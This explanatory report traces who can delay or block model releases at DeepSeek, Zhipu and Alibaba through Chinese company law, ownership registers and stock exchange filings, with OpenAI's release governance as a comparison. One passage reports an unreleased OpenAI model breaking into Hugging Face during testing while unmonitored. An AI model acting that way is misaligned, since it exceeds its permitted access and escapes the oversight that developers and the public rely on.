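# Who can halt a model release at Chinese frontier AI developers: what public records show

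## What it means to be able to halt a model release in China

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, and several of them publish those models for anyone to download. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it as probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. Somebody in the company decides to go ahead with a launch like that, and the same person or someone else could decide to stop it. Halt authority is the power to delay, block or withdraw a model, whether or not anyone has ever exercised that power.

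Suppose that on the evening before a launch, an engineer finds that the model gives working help with building a biological weapon. Who could stop the launch? It might be the founder, the head of research, a board, a security team, a large shareholder or a government official. Chinese developers have published little that answers the question directly. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades nine developers. The answer therefore has to come from documents written for other purposes, such as company registrations, stock exchange filings and regulatory records.

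### Four decisions under one word

"Release" covers at least four decisions. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it (known as open weights). It can keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. It can offer the model to the Chinese public in a consumer app, which involves the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. It can also use the model internally, on its own code and research, before anyone outside the company has seen it.

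One person may control all four decisions, which is quite likely in a small company. In a large company, the head of a research team might control the upload of weights, a cloud business might control the API, and product and legal staff might control the app. Internal use might begin without a formal decision. Proof that a compliance officer can hold back an app therefore does not show that the same officer can stop an upload of weights.

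The split matters most because the four differ in what a developer can undo. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers without using Zhipu's API. If Zhipu had then deleted the files and closed the API, CAISI's copy would still have worked. Anyone who hosts the model can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. For open weights, the authority to halt a release is therefore useful only before the upload, because afterwards the developer can only take down its own download page.

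A developer that offers a model only through an API or an app can still withdraw it after release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, in June 2026, within days of its public release. The order could be effective only because Anthropic had kept the model on servers it controlled. It also shows that the decision to halt a model can come from outside the company. Suspension cannot take back what users already have, such as the answers they have received and the software they have written with them.

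Internal use may not be the easiest of the four to stop, even though the model has not left the company. In summer 2026, an unreleased model from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's account that nobody was monitoring the model at the time because the company had underestimated it. No launch was pending, so an official who could only block launches would have had no launch to block.

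### Formal authority, effective authority and the evidence for each

Formal authority is a power that a law, company charter, contract or written policy gives to a named person or body. Effective authority is the ability to make a decision that others follow in practice, with or without a written power. The same person often has both, but not always. A board may have the formal power to overrule the chief executive, yet learn of a launch only from the news. A founder who holds no office in the subsidiary that trains the models may be able to stop a launch with a phone call. An engineer who has the password to the company's Hugging Face account can delay an upload for an hour or so, but this hardly counts as either kind of authority, because the delay would end as soon as somebody senior noticed.

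The best evidence of effective authority is a record of a named person refusing a release and the model not going out. Such records are rare because companies have little reason to announce what they held back, and their absence proves nothing about whether the power exists. The second-best evidence is a document granting the power. It is the best evidence of formal authority and may settle that question, but it doesn't show whether anyone would obey. Third is a statement by someone placed to know, such as an executive, a director or a regulator. They choose their words loosely and have reasons to flatter their own institutions, so a statement alone deserves less weight than a binding document. The weakest evidence is inference from share ownership or a job title, but investigators of Chinese developers have to rely on it heavily.

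### An explicit example: OpenAI

The clearest example of good evidence about who can halt a release is the appendix on decision-making in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair and may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course.

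An outsider can learn from one page who could stop an OpenAI launch the evening before. The chief executive can, and so can the board if it hears of the danger in time. The advisory group can stop it only if the chief executive agrees. Besides public launches, OpenAI's policy covers powerful agents that only its own staff use, and it treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a fresh review.

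Under this arrangement, the committee reviews a release and the board can reverse it. Other documents give the committee more power. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, set out the terms of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, under which the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI's separate announcement about the committee described a power to delay launches that it holds "along with the full board". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, described a weaker power to Fortune (2025), saying that the committee can "request delays" until the company has put certain measures in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Even with this much documentation, the three descriptions of the committee's power do not quite match,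 and none reports a case in which the committee used it.

Some policies state when a release must be halted but not who can halt it, so they can be mistaken for grants of power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. It identifies the decision-makers only through a cross-reference to the appendix of the other policy, which names the chief executive and the board. Safety pledges often take this form, and a pledge that names no decision-maker is weak evidence about who can halt a release, however firm its wording.

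OpenAI has also publicly halted work on a model, though it halted training and not a release. In August 2026 it slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. It then paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Knowing that OpenAI paused does not show who inside the company has the authority to halt, because the record would have to tie the pause to a person or a body. OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the division of powers in the 2025 version may since have changed.

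Not all American developers meet this standard. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives. Unclear authority to halt a release is common in the industry, and Chinese developers differ mainly in how little they have published about it.

### Who decides in a Chinese company

Where a company has published no policy on releases, we start with the law's default rules. For companies established in mainland China, these are in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a revision in force since 1 July 2024. It contains no rule about AI models, but it does determine who may give orders to whom in a company. The rules below apply to limited liability companies, the usual form of a private business. A joint stock company, the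 form that a mainland company takes when it lists its shares, has the same main organs under a separate chapter.

The shareholders' meeting is the company's highest body, described in Article 58 as "the authority of the company". Under Article 59 it elects and replaces directors, amends the articles of association (the company's charter) and decides on mergers or dissolution. Article 59 does not list product approval among the meeting's powers, but the charter can add others. Shareholders vote in proportion to their capital unless the charter provides otherwise. An ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes, and a change to the charter needs two thirds. The meeting can influence a launch indirectly through its power to dismiss a director with effect from the same day.

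Timing limits shareholders' power to halt a release. They must normally have 15 days' notice of a meeting, which is too slow if the launch is the next day. Shareholders can decide in writing without meeting if they all agree, and a sole shareholder can simply decide in writing. Written decisions therefore allow a company with one dominant owner and a few friendly partners to act overnight, but probably not a company with many investors.

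The board of directors decides the company's business plans, sets its basic management rules, and appoints and dismisses the general manager. This makes the board the most natural body to hold formal authority to stop a launch. It can act only when more than half of the directors are present, and a resolution needs votes from more than half of all directors, not just those present. A company that is relatively small or has few shareholders may instead have a single director, who exercises all the board's powers and may also be the general manager. In that case, one person can have formal authority over every step from the business plan to the model's upload, without legally needing a colleague's consent.

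The general manager runs the company day to day and is usually the person staff would call. The law does not list the manager's powers, which come from the company's charter or are delegated by the board. The title alone therefore does not establish whether a particular manager could cancel a launch without asking first.

Most companies of any size also have a board of supervisors, or an audit committee of directors in its place. Supervisors can require directors and executives to correct conduct that damages the company's interests, and employee representatives must hold at least a third of the board's seats. In principle, a worried engineer's warning could reach people with a right to object through this board. But supervisors would have to argue that a dangerous launch damages the company's own interests, and they can only demand correction, not directly block a product.

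Outsiders misread the role of legal representative more often than any other. The legal representative is the person registered to act in the company's name, and Article 10 requires that person to be a director or manager who carries out the company's affairs. A contract signed by the legal representative binds the company, even if the charter or the shareholders had limited that person's powers, as long as the other party acted in good faith. The legal representative could, for instance, sign the notice that ends a hosting contract, but the role does not by itself give anyone authority over colleagues. The legal representative is the founder at some companies and a trusted deputy who signs papers at others.

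Someone who holds no office can also control a company. Article 265 of the law defines an actual controller as any person who can exert actual control over a company through investment relationships, agreements "or other arrangements". That control can come from a majority stake, a chain of partnerships, or a contract in which several shareholders agree to vote together. Of all the terms in the law, this comes closest to effective authority, and a researcher should look for it first, though it concerns control of the company as a whole. It is a strong inference that an actual controller could stop a release, but a weaker one that this person follows releases closely enough to do so.

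Article 18 provides for a Communist Party organisation in companies and requires companies to give it the conditions it needs for its activities. The article does not give the organisation a vote on business decisions. Whether it has one by other means depends on the Party's own rules and the company's charter.

### DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer and founded DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. Because its shares are not publicly traded, it does not have to publish a prospectus or annual report, so outsiders must rely mostly on the company register. Article 32 requires the register to show the legal representative and the names of a limited liability company's shareholders, which is enough to begin tracing who owns the company. Meeting minutes and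 board resolutions would be the most useful records, but Article 57 opens them to shareholders, and hardly anyone else can see them.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, in Hong Kong, and it has since announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai, as CAISI notes. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its directors, large shareholders and any agreements among them to vote together, and it risks legal liability if it misleads investors. Formal authority at the top of Zhipu is therefore far easier to document than at DeepSeek. However, a prospectus is written for investors, who don't usually ask who approves the upload of a model.

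Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It discloses more than the other two developers, but its disclosures cover the whole group, in which a model launch is a small event. The listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so the Company Law governs its mainland subsidiaries but not the parent. A subsidiary is a legal person with its own registered officers, but a business division need not be a legal person and may not appear in the register. The Future of Life Institute describes safety work at Alibaba in two layers, one in the team that builds Qwen and one in the group's security team. An investigator could therefore check whether either team, both below the group's executives, has refused a release, but the description is not evidence that either could enforce a refusal.

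## Reading company registration records: DeepSeek

For a private developer such as DeepSeek, the company register is the main public record of who controls it. The Chinese government publishes the register online as the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. Commercial platforms, chiefly Qichacha and Tianyancha, copy its entries and add ownership charts, and most news reports about DeepSeek's shareholders quote one of these platforms. An investigator would work through the register in this order:

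1. Find the company's exact Chinese legal name and its unified social credit code, an 18-character identifier that no other company shares.
2. Open its entry on the official system or, failing that, on a platform.
3. Record the legal representative, directors, managers and supervisors.
4. List the direct shareholders, with the amount of capital each has subscribed as well as the percentage.
5. Look up every shareholder that is itself a company or partnership, and repeat until the chain ends in individuals or government bodies. For a partnership, also note which partner manages it.
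6. Read the change log, which dates each alteration to the entry.

In *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, Barboza (2025) writes that China's ownership records are among the most detailed in the world and that the challenge is connecting them rather than finding them. He runs WireScreen, which sells a database of such records, so he has a commercial reason to make both points.

The records can be hard to find from outside mainland China. The official system is in Chinese and may not load over a foreign connection, and the platforms may require a mainland phone number to view a full entry. An investigator who cannot get in has to rely on resellers such as WireScreen or on news reports that quote the register. In that case, it helps to record both the date the company filed the change and the date the reporter looked it up.

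### Finding the right company

According to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a Chinese company's legal name is often unrelated to its brand. DeepSeek is an easier case because its legal name contains 深度求索, the Chinese form of the brand. The main company is 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司 (Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company), with the code 91330105MACPN4X08Y. A second company has the same name except that it begins with 北京 (Beijing), and its code is 91110108MACH0EMG3N. These details come from the register extracts in *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile by Exovera, a data firm with government and commercial clients.

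The Hangzhou company owns all of the Beijing company, so whoever controls the Hangzhou company controls both. They are still separate legal entities with their own officers, which matters because the Beijing company, not its parent, signed the safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance issued in December 2024.

The register lists no High-Flyer company among DeepSeek's direct shareholders, although Fortune (2026) described DeepSeek as "owned by hedge fund Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management". In Exovera's extracts, DeepSeek and High-Flyer have the same telephone number and Hangzhou office building, and Liang Wenfeng is the largest owner of both. They are sister companies under one founder, so running High-Flyer does not in itself give its managers authority over DeepSeek.

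### Pei Tian's posts and Liang Wenfeng's control

In January 2025 the register listed Pei Tian, not Liang, as legal representative, executive director and general manager of both DeepSeek companies. "Executive director" was the usual title for the only director of a small Chinese company, so Pei Tian appears to have held the powers of a full board as well as those of general manager, and on paper could have cancelled a launch alone. Exovera's list of key people identifies Liang only as founder. The company's supervisor, Wang Miaojun, headed compliance at one of High-Flyer's fund businesses, so the only officer with a legal right to object to management's conduct worked for another of Liang's firms.

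Pei Tian was still the Hangzhou company's legal representative in late November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026), a notice on the financial portal Eastmoney that quotes Qichacha. The notice does not mention the directors or the general manager, but a legal representative has to be a director or manager, so Pei Tian must still hold at least one of those posts. DeepSeek may have added other directors since January 2025, particularly after taking outside money. Pei Tian's posts at the Beijing company are as listed in the 2025 extract and may have changed too.

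Liang, not the legal representative, was the person in charge of DeepSeek. According to Exovera, the company's researchers all reported directly to him. Journalists call him the chief executive, but the register doesn't use that title, and the equivalent post is general manager. Pei Tian had formal authority over the company's daily business, but Liang controls the votes that choose its directors and could replace one who defied him. If Liang and Pei disagreed about a launch, Liang would almost certainly prevail.

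Liang's many other registered roles are less informative than they look. The headline of DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) credits him with posts at 16 companies, but the text, taken from Tianyancha, describes 16 companies with some link to him, and he is a shareholder in most of them. Owning shares in a company does not make someone a director, so readers can easily misread the headline as evidence that Liang sits on 16 boards.

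### Calculating look-through ownership

Direct shareholdings can hide almost all of an owner's stake. In January 2025, Liang directly held 1% of the Hangzhou company, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 99%. Look-through ownership is a person's total share, including what they hold through other companies and partnerships. It is calculated by multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership that leads to the person, then adding the results.

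Liang held 50.1% of Cheng'en in his own name. Two other entities held the remaining 49.9%, and he owned about 68.2% of each. His share of Cheng'en was therefore 50.1% plus 68.2% of 49.9%, or about 84.1%. His share of DeepSeek was 1% plus 84.1% of 99%, or 84.3%.

The 68.2% comes from a table that Exovera labelled as the High-Flyer group's holdings. The label seems to be wrong, because the table shows the group owning 85% of its own parent company, which makes little sense. Barboza attributes an 85% stake in High-Flyer to Liang personally, and the whole table is consistent if the figures are his. Recalculating a total from its parts is the quickest way to catch such errors, and it is the reason to record subscribed amounts as well as percentages.

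### The capital increase of April 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek raised its registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to pay in, from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang supplied all of the increase, Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, citing Tianyancha. His direct contribution rose from 0.1 million to 5.1 million yuan, or from 1% to 34% of the total. Cheng'en's contribution stayed at 9.9 million yuan, so its share fell from 99% to 66%.

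The new percentage attracted attention because it is just over one third, enough to block the few shareholder resolutions that need two thirds of the votes. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* lists charter amendments, changes in capital, mergers and dissolution among these resolutions. A shareholder with 34% cannot pass a resolution alone, but if that shareholder votes against one of these, the others have only 66% of the votes, slightly less than the 66.7% they need.

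The veto does not cover model releases, but it could affect them indirectly. For instance, a holder of 34% could block a charter amendment creating a safety committee with power over launches. The holder could not block an ordinary resolution to replace the director, and the new director could then decide about launches.

The direct veto was also easy to lose. Liang's 5.1 million yuan exceeds one third only while total capital is below 15.3 million, so issuing 0.3 million in new shares would end it. DeepSeek issued far more than that within three months. Liang didn't need a veto in April because his own votes and those of the Cheng'en partnership, which he controlled, gave him control of the whole company. His protection came from controlling Cheng'en rather than from the 34% stake, which DIGITIMES presents as protection before outside investors arrived.

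Liu also reported that Liang's "effective ownership is now 84.3 percent". If he held 34% directly, the other 50.3% had to come through Cheng'en, which owned 66%, so he would have needed to own about 76% of Cheng'en. But the January 2025 records put his share of that partnership at 84.1%, which would make his total after the increase 89.5%. His total before the increase was also 84.3%, so Tianyancha had most likely updated the direct shares but not the total.

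Later figures support this explanation, as the recalculated totals below show. They assume that Liang has owned 84.1% of Cheng'en throughout.

| Date | Registered capital (million yuan) | Liang directly | Cheng'en | New investors' partnerships | National AI fund | Liang's total as published | Liang's total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10.00 | 1.0% | 99.0% | none | none | 84.3% | 84.3% |
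| April 2026 | 15.00 | 34.0% | 66.0% | none | none | 84.3% | 89.5% |
| July–August 2026 | 16.45 | 31.0% | 60.2% | 8.5% | 0.28% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| November 2026 | 19.92 | 25.6% | 49.7% | 24.3% | 0.39% | 67.4% | 67.4% |

The published totals match in every row except April 2026. This shows that WireScreen's August figure of 81.6% follows from filings that others have reported, so readers don't have to rely on WireScreen alone. The 84.1% could still be out of date, because WireScreen and the Chinese platforms may all be using the same old record of Cheng'en's partners.

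### Outside investors and their votes

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan that included money from Liang himself. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) first reported the deal's unusual structure in The Information, a technology news site. According to The Standard's summary of their report, investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages rather than into DeepSeek, could not sell for five years, and received no votes. The sole exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state-backed fund, which invested directly and, according to The Paypers, kept its voting rights. Reuters could not immediately verify the terms.

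The register later confirmed the ownership structure described in the press account. 东方财富网 (Eastmoney)'s *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that two new shareholders appeared in July, a partnership named Hangzhou Chengli with about 8.52% and the national fund with about 0.28%. Chengli's investors were the internet company Tencent, with over a third, the battery maker CATL, NetEase, JD.com and several investment firms. The ban on selling and the lack of votes are contract terms, which the register does not contain, so the evidence for them still comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

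A second round followed in November. Thirty-one investors joined a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which took 17.27% of DeepSeek. The round was reportedly worth 105.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site, describes the same terms as in June, under which investors put money into the partnership but got no votes. The national fund also bought a little more, raising its direct stake to 0.39%, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

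The register records how much capital each shareholder subscribed, but not the price paid. Chengyan subscribed 3.44 million yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital and paid far more for it. The filings still allow a rough check on the press figures. Tencent reportedly put in 10 billion yuan and owns 9.57% of Chengyan, which implies about 104.5 billion yuan for the whole partnership, very close to the reported size of the round.

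Another press figure is harder to reconcile with the register. Liang reportedly invested about 20 billion yuan of his own money in the June round, and Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, present his decision to lead the round as a way to keep control. But his subscribed capital was 5.1 million yuan in both April and November. The money may have come in with the April increase, it may have bought no new shares, or the report may be wrong.

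Voting power matters more than financial stake in deciding who can halt a release, and the two differ sharply at DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the company that manages both investor partnerships. Chengce's stake in Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors arrived, but it remained the managing partner. A reporter at the technology site ITHome (IT之家) consulted the official register directly for *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), which concludes that Liang keeps control while the investors share in the profits.

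Liang can direct an estimated 99.6% of the votes, counting the whole stake of each entity he controls. He holds 25.6% himself. Another company manages Cheng'en's 49.7%, and he owned about 68% of that company in early 2025. Chengce manages the 24.3% that belongs to the two investor partnerships. The national fund holds the remaining 0.39%. Liang's look-through share, which multiplies his ownership through each entity, is 67.4%. The voting estimate assumes that the managing partner casts each partnership's votes freely, which is the normal arrangement but depends on partnership agreements that are not public.

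Reporting on the negotiations also suggests that outsiders had little influence. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, quotes a person familiar with the November round. According to this person, some investors asked for better terms and were almost always told there was no room to negotiate. They also received little information about the company. It seems very unlikely that these investors obtained a private right to stop model releases, though one anonymous account cannot rule it out.

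WireScreen describes the national fund's holding as the smallest stake but the only outside one with voting rights. With 0.39%, the fund cannot carry or block a resolution at a meeting. But unlike Tencent and the other partners, it is a direct shareholder, which gives it two small advantages. It can inspect minutes and board resolutions, and it can delay Liang if he tries to replace the director. Before July 2026, Liang and Cheng'en were the only shareholders and could have replaced the director overnight with a written resolution. The fund can now refuse to sign one, which forces a meeting with the usual 15 days' notice. A director who refused to publish a model might therefore keep the post two weeks longer, although nothing suggests that the fund has ever involved itself in a launch.

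### Government money behind private shareholders

Tracing a company's shareholders to their own owners can also reveal state investment. The clearest example is Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. Its Chinese operating company has 13 direct shareholders, including its founder Yang Zhilin (51.8%), Tencent, and various funds and partnerships, but no government bodies. In August 2026, WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships to their investors and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The largest stakes belonged to the national pension reserve fund (7.4%) and the Shenzhen finance bureau (2.7%), and the smallest was 0.1%.

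Unlike Liang's 81.6%, the Moonshot total is hard to recalculate from news reports, because WireScreen has published only some of the stakes that make it up. The total also depends on what counts as the state. WireScreen recorded 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for government guidance funds separately, and left out 1.8% that belongs to state-linked insurers.

Even if the 18.1% is exact, it is weak evidence of who could stop a Moonshot release. It is the combined stake of a pension fund, several city governments and several district offices, which have no known agreement to act together. Most of them are probably passive investors in a fund whose manager casts the votes. Their power at shareholders' meetings may be closer to the zero on the direct register than to 18.1%. Look-through ownership shows who profits from a company, and it is evidence of control only when the same person also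 manages the entities in between.

DeepSeek has taken on similar state investment since WireScreen's August report, which put state ownership at 0.28%. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, cites media reports that state capital supplied 27% of the November round. China Mobile and China Telecom are partners in Chengyan. Investors in the round bought about 17.4% of DeepSeek, so the state's share comes to slightly under 5% of the company, nearly all of it without voting rights.

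### Where the register misleads

The Chinese register covers only companies registered in mainland China. Many Chinese start-ups have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, where founders and foreign investors keep their shares. That company's shareholders usually become public only if it lists on an exchange, so the mainland entry can be accurate and still omit the group's ultimate owners. DeepSeek seems to have no foreign parent, since its large investors bought into partnerships that own the Hangzhou company and it reportedly plans to list in Shanghai.

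Registration records can also mislead when a nominee holds shares in their own name on another's behalf. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Tencent's co-founder Pony Ma and 1.0% to another co-founder, Xu Chenye, and describes the two men's exposure as personal. A simpler explanation is that they may be the registered owners of a Tencent vehicle, since Chinese internet groups often register mainland companies in the names of founders or staff and control them by contract. Tencent's vehicles owned about a third of Chengli, which owned 8.52% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's stake was about 2.8%, nearly the same as the founders' combined 2.7%. If Ma and Xu are nominees, an investigator who relied on the register would identify them as the investors instead of Tencent.

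Employee counts in company profiles can be out of date. Exovera's profile, dated 31 January 2025, lists four employees with social insurance at the Hangzhou company. Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) gives four as the number for 2023 and reports that it had reached 46 by 2025. Exovera itself also reported 139 research staff. A reader who took the figure of four as current, when it was more than a year old, might have dismissed the Hangzhou company as an empty shell.

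The most serious limitation is that the register shows who can replace the managers, not who approves a launch. DeepSeek's entry does not show whether Liang reads safety test results, whether a research lead can hold back an upload, or who has the password to the company's Hugging Face page. Liang controls 99.6% of the votes, so he could very likely stop any release he knew about, but this is much weaker evidence that he would hear of a problem in time.

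DeepSeek's articles of association are the document most likely to show who can halt a release, but the public register gives only the date they changed, not their text. IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 DeepSeek recorded a change of investors, filed new articles and added telecommunications services to its permitted business. The new articles could contain special rights for the national fund, a larger board or a list of decisions that need shareholders' consent.

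DeepSeek reportedly plans to submit a prospectus for Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, at the end of 2026 and to list in 2027 (刘). The prospectus would have to name the directors and describe any special voting arrangements, as Zhipu's does.

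## Reading stock exchange filings: Zhipu and Alibaba

Zhipu and Alibaba both publish their stock exchange filings on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's free document site. Readers can check each document for a passage that gives a named person or committee a say over model releases. A statement that a director "oversees technology strategy" isn't enough because it identifies the person but not the power to stop a launch, though the director may well have that power.

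Searching by stock code (2513 for Zhipu, 9988 for Alibaba) is safer than searching by name. Zhipu changed its English name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co., Ltd. on 22 June 2026 but kept its Chinese name.

### Which filings to open

| Filing | Where to look | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Chapters on directors, controlling shareholders, regulation and risk factors | A director whose stated duties include approving releases, or an ethics body that can refuse one |
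| Annual report | Business review and corporate governance report | A launch that the company delayed, with the name of whoever delayed it |
| Articles of association | Powers of the shareholders' meeting, board and general manager | A clause that reserves product approval for one of them |
| Board committees' terms of reference | List of duties | Authority over technology risk that extends to stopping a product |
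| Circulars and poll results for shareholders' meetings | Resolutions, internal policies and shareholdings | A release policy, or a vote about a model |

Useful English search terms are "launch", "release", "open source", "ethics" and "veto". The Chinese versions of Hong Kong filings mostly use traditional characters, so a search for 开源 (open source) may not find 開源. The word 安全 means both safety and security, and many passages containing it concern data protection.

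### Zhipu's shareholders

Five people and three partnerships, who agreed on 5 April 2023 to act in concert (vote the same way), held 30.2% of Zhipu when it listed in January 2026. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), an announcement of 1 June, gives their combined stake as 29.84%. The stake fell because Zhipu sold another 5.6 million shares in February, which diluted the group's 133 million shares. Hong Kong's listing rules treat a holder of 30% of the votes as a controlling shareholder, and Zhipu still uses that label for the group even though its stake is now below 30%.

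The individual holdings come from 智谱's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), the company's record of the votes at its annual meeting. The percentages are calculated from the share counts.

| Member of the group | Shares (million) | Share of Zhipu, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huihui (partnership) | 39.48 | 8.86% |
| Beijing Lianpai (partnership) | 34.04 | 7.63% |
| Zhideng (partnership) | 27.20 | 6.10% |
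| Tang Jie | 26.84 | 6.02% |
| Li Juanzi | 3.37 | 0.76% |
| Liu Debing, chairman | 0.93 | 0.21% |
| Xu Bin | 0.80 | 0.18% |
| Zhang Peng, chief executive | 0.40 | 0.09% |

The chairman and the chief executive own very little of Zhipu in their own names, although they may own more through the partnerships. The partnerships hold three quarters of the group's votes, so it matters who manages them. Readers can find this out from the company register by following the same steps that led from DeepSeek's partnerships to Liang Wenfeng.

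The agreement covers the members' rights as shareholders. Liu, Zhang and Li are also directors, but Zhipu's description of the agreement mentions no obligation for them to vote together on the board. The description also omits what happens when members disagree, so it does not show whether one of them leads the group.

Together the eight have strong influence at shareholders' meetings but not full control. Holders of 78% of the shares took part in the June meeting, which gave the group about 38% of the votes present. That was enough to block any resolution that needs two thirds, such as a change to the articles. To pass an ordinary resolution, such as one replacing a director, the group would have needed about a fifth of the other votes, while opponents would have needed about four fifths of them to pass one against it.

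Government bodies held 4.9% of Zhipu at listing and Tsinghua University held 3.5%. The university's figure matches the 15.5 million shares held by Huakong Technology Transfer, its technology-transfer company. The government figure is harder to check because doing so requires tracing the investors behind several funds. Unlike most of DeepSeek's investors, these shareholders can vote, but their combined 8.4% is too little to block anything even if they all voted together. Tsinghua may have more influence through people than through shares. Tang Jie led the team that founded Zhipu and is a professor of computer science at the university, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026).

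By November the group's percentage had fallen again because Zhipu had issued 41.7 million more shares. 智谱's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026), the record of an extraordinary meeting, shows that the interested shareholders Zhipu barred from the vote together held 138,576,763 unlisted shares. The group and Huakong held exactly that number in June, so neither seems to have sold unlisted shares. The group also had 10 million listed shares in June, but the November record does not show these separately. Its stake was therefore about 27.3% if it had kept them all and 25.2% if it had sold them all.

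### Zhipu's board and executives

Zhipu has nine directors, so a board resolution needs five votes. The executive directors are Liu Debing, who chairs the board, Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan. Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng are non-executive directors, and Yang Qiang, Xie Deren and Xu Wenming are independent. The concert group has three seats, so even with Zhang Xiaohan's vote it would have only four votes.

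The law gives the chairman of a joint stock company limited duties, which are to call and run board meetings and to check that the company carries out the board's resolutions. Under these rules, Liu cannot cancel a launch alone unless the articles or the board have given him that power. Judging only by his title, Zhang Peng, the chief executive, most likely holds day-to-day authority over releases.

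If Zhang Peng wanted to go ahead with a release and Liu did not, Liu could call a board meeting. A third of the directors can also demand a meeting, which the chairman must then call within ten days. The concert group's three directors are exactly a third of the board, so they could force a discussion even if they could not win the vote. Ten days is too long to wait if a danger is found the evening before a launch, but the board can meet sooner if its members agree the matter is urgent.

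Tang Jie led Zhipu's founding team and is the group's largest individual shareholder, but he is not on the board. His stake and scientific standing make it plausible that Zhipu's researchers would hold back a model if he asked them to, though no filing records him making such a request.

Zhipu's board has a remuneration committee and a nomination committee, and the exchange's rules also require an audit committee. Xu Wenming joined the board on 22 June 2026 and became chair of the remuneration committee and a member of the nomination committee the same day. An audit committee usually oversees risk management and internal controls, so its terms of reference are the most likely place to find a duty that could extend to model safety, though overseeing a risk system is a weaker power than blocking a product.

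### What Zhipu's filings contain about models

The June meeting is a good test of whether Zhipu's shareholders have a say over releases. Zhipu sent out the agenda on 1 June, released GLM-5.2, its most capable published model at the time, on 16 June, and held the meeting on 22 June. None of the 21 resolutions was about releasing GLM-5.2 or future models. The closest was a plan for spending the money from a planned share sale, which shareholders approved. It allocated 12 billion of the 15 billion yuan to foundation models.

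Shareholders would also have been too slow to stop an imminent launch, since Zhipu gave 21 days' notice of its June meeting and 15 days' notice of its November meeting.

At the June meeting, shareholders also approved new or amended versions of eight internal policies, none of which is about releasing or testing models. Two set the procedures for shareholders' meetings and board meetings, and one covers the work of independent directors. The other five cover transactions with related parties, guarantees, investments, financial dealings with affiliates, and the use of funds raised from investors.

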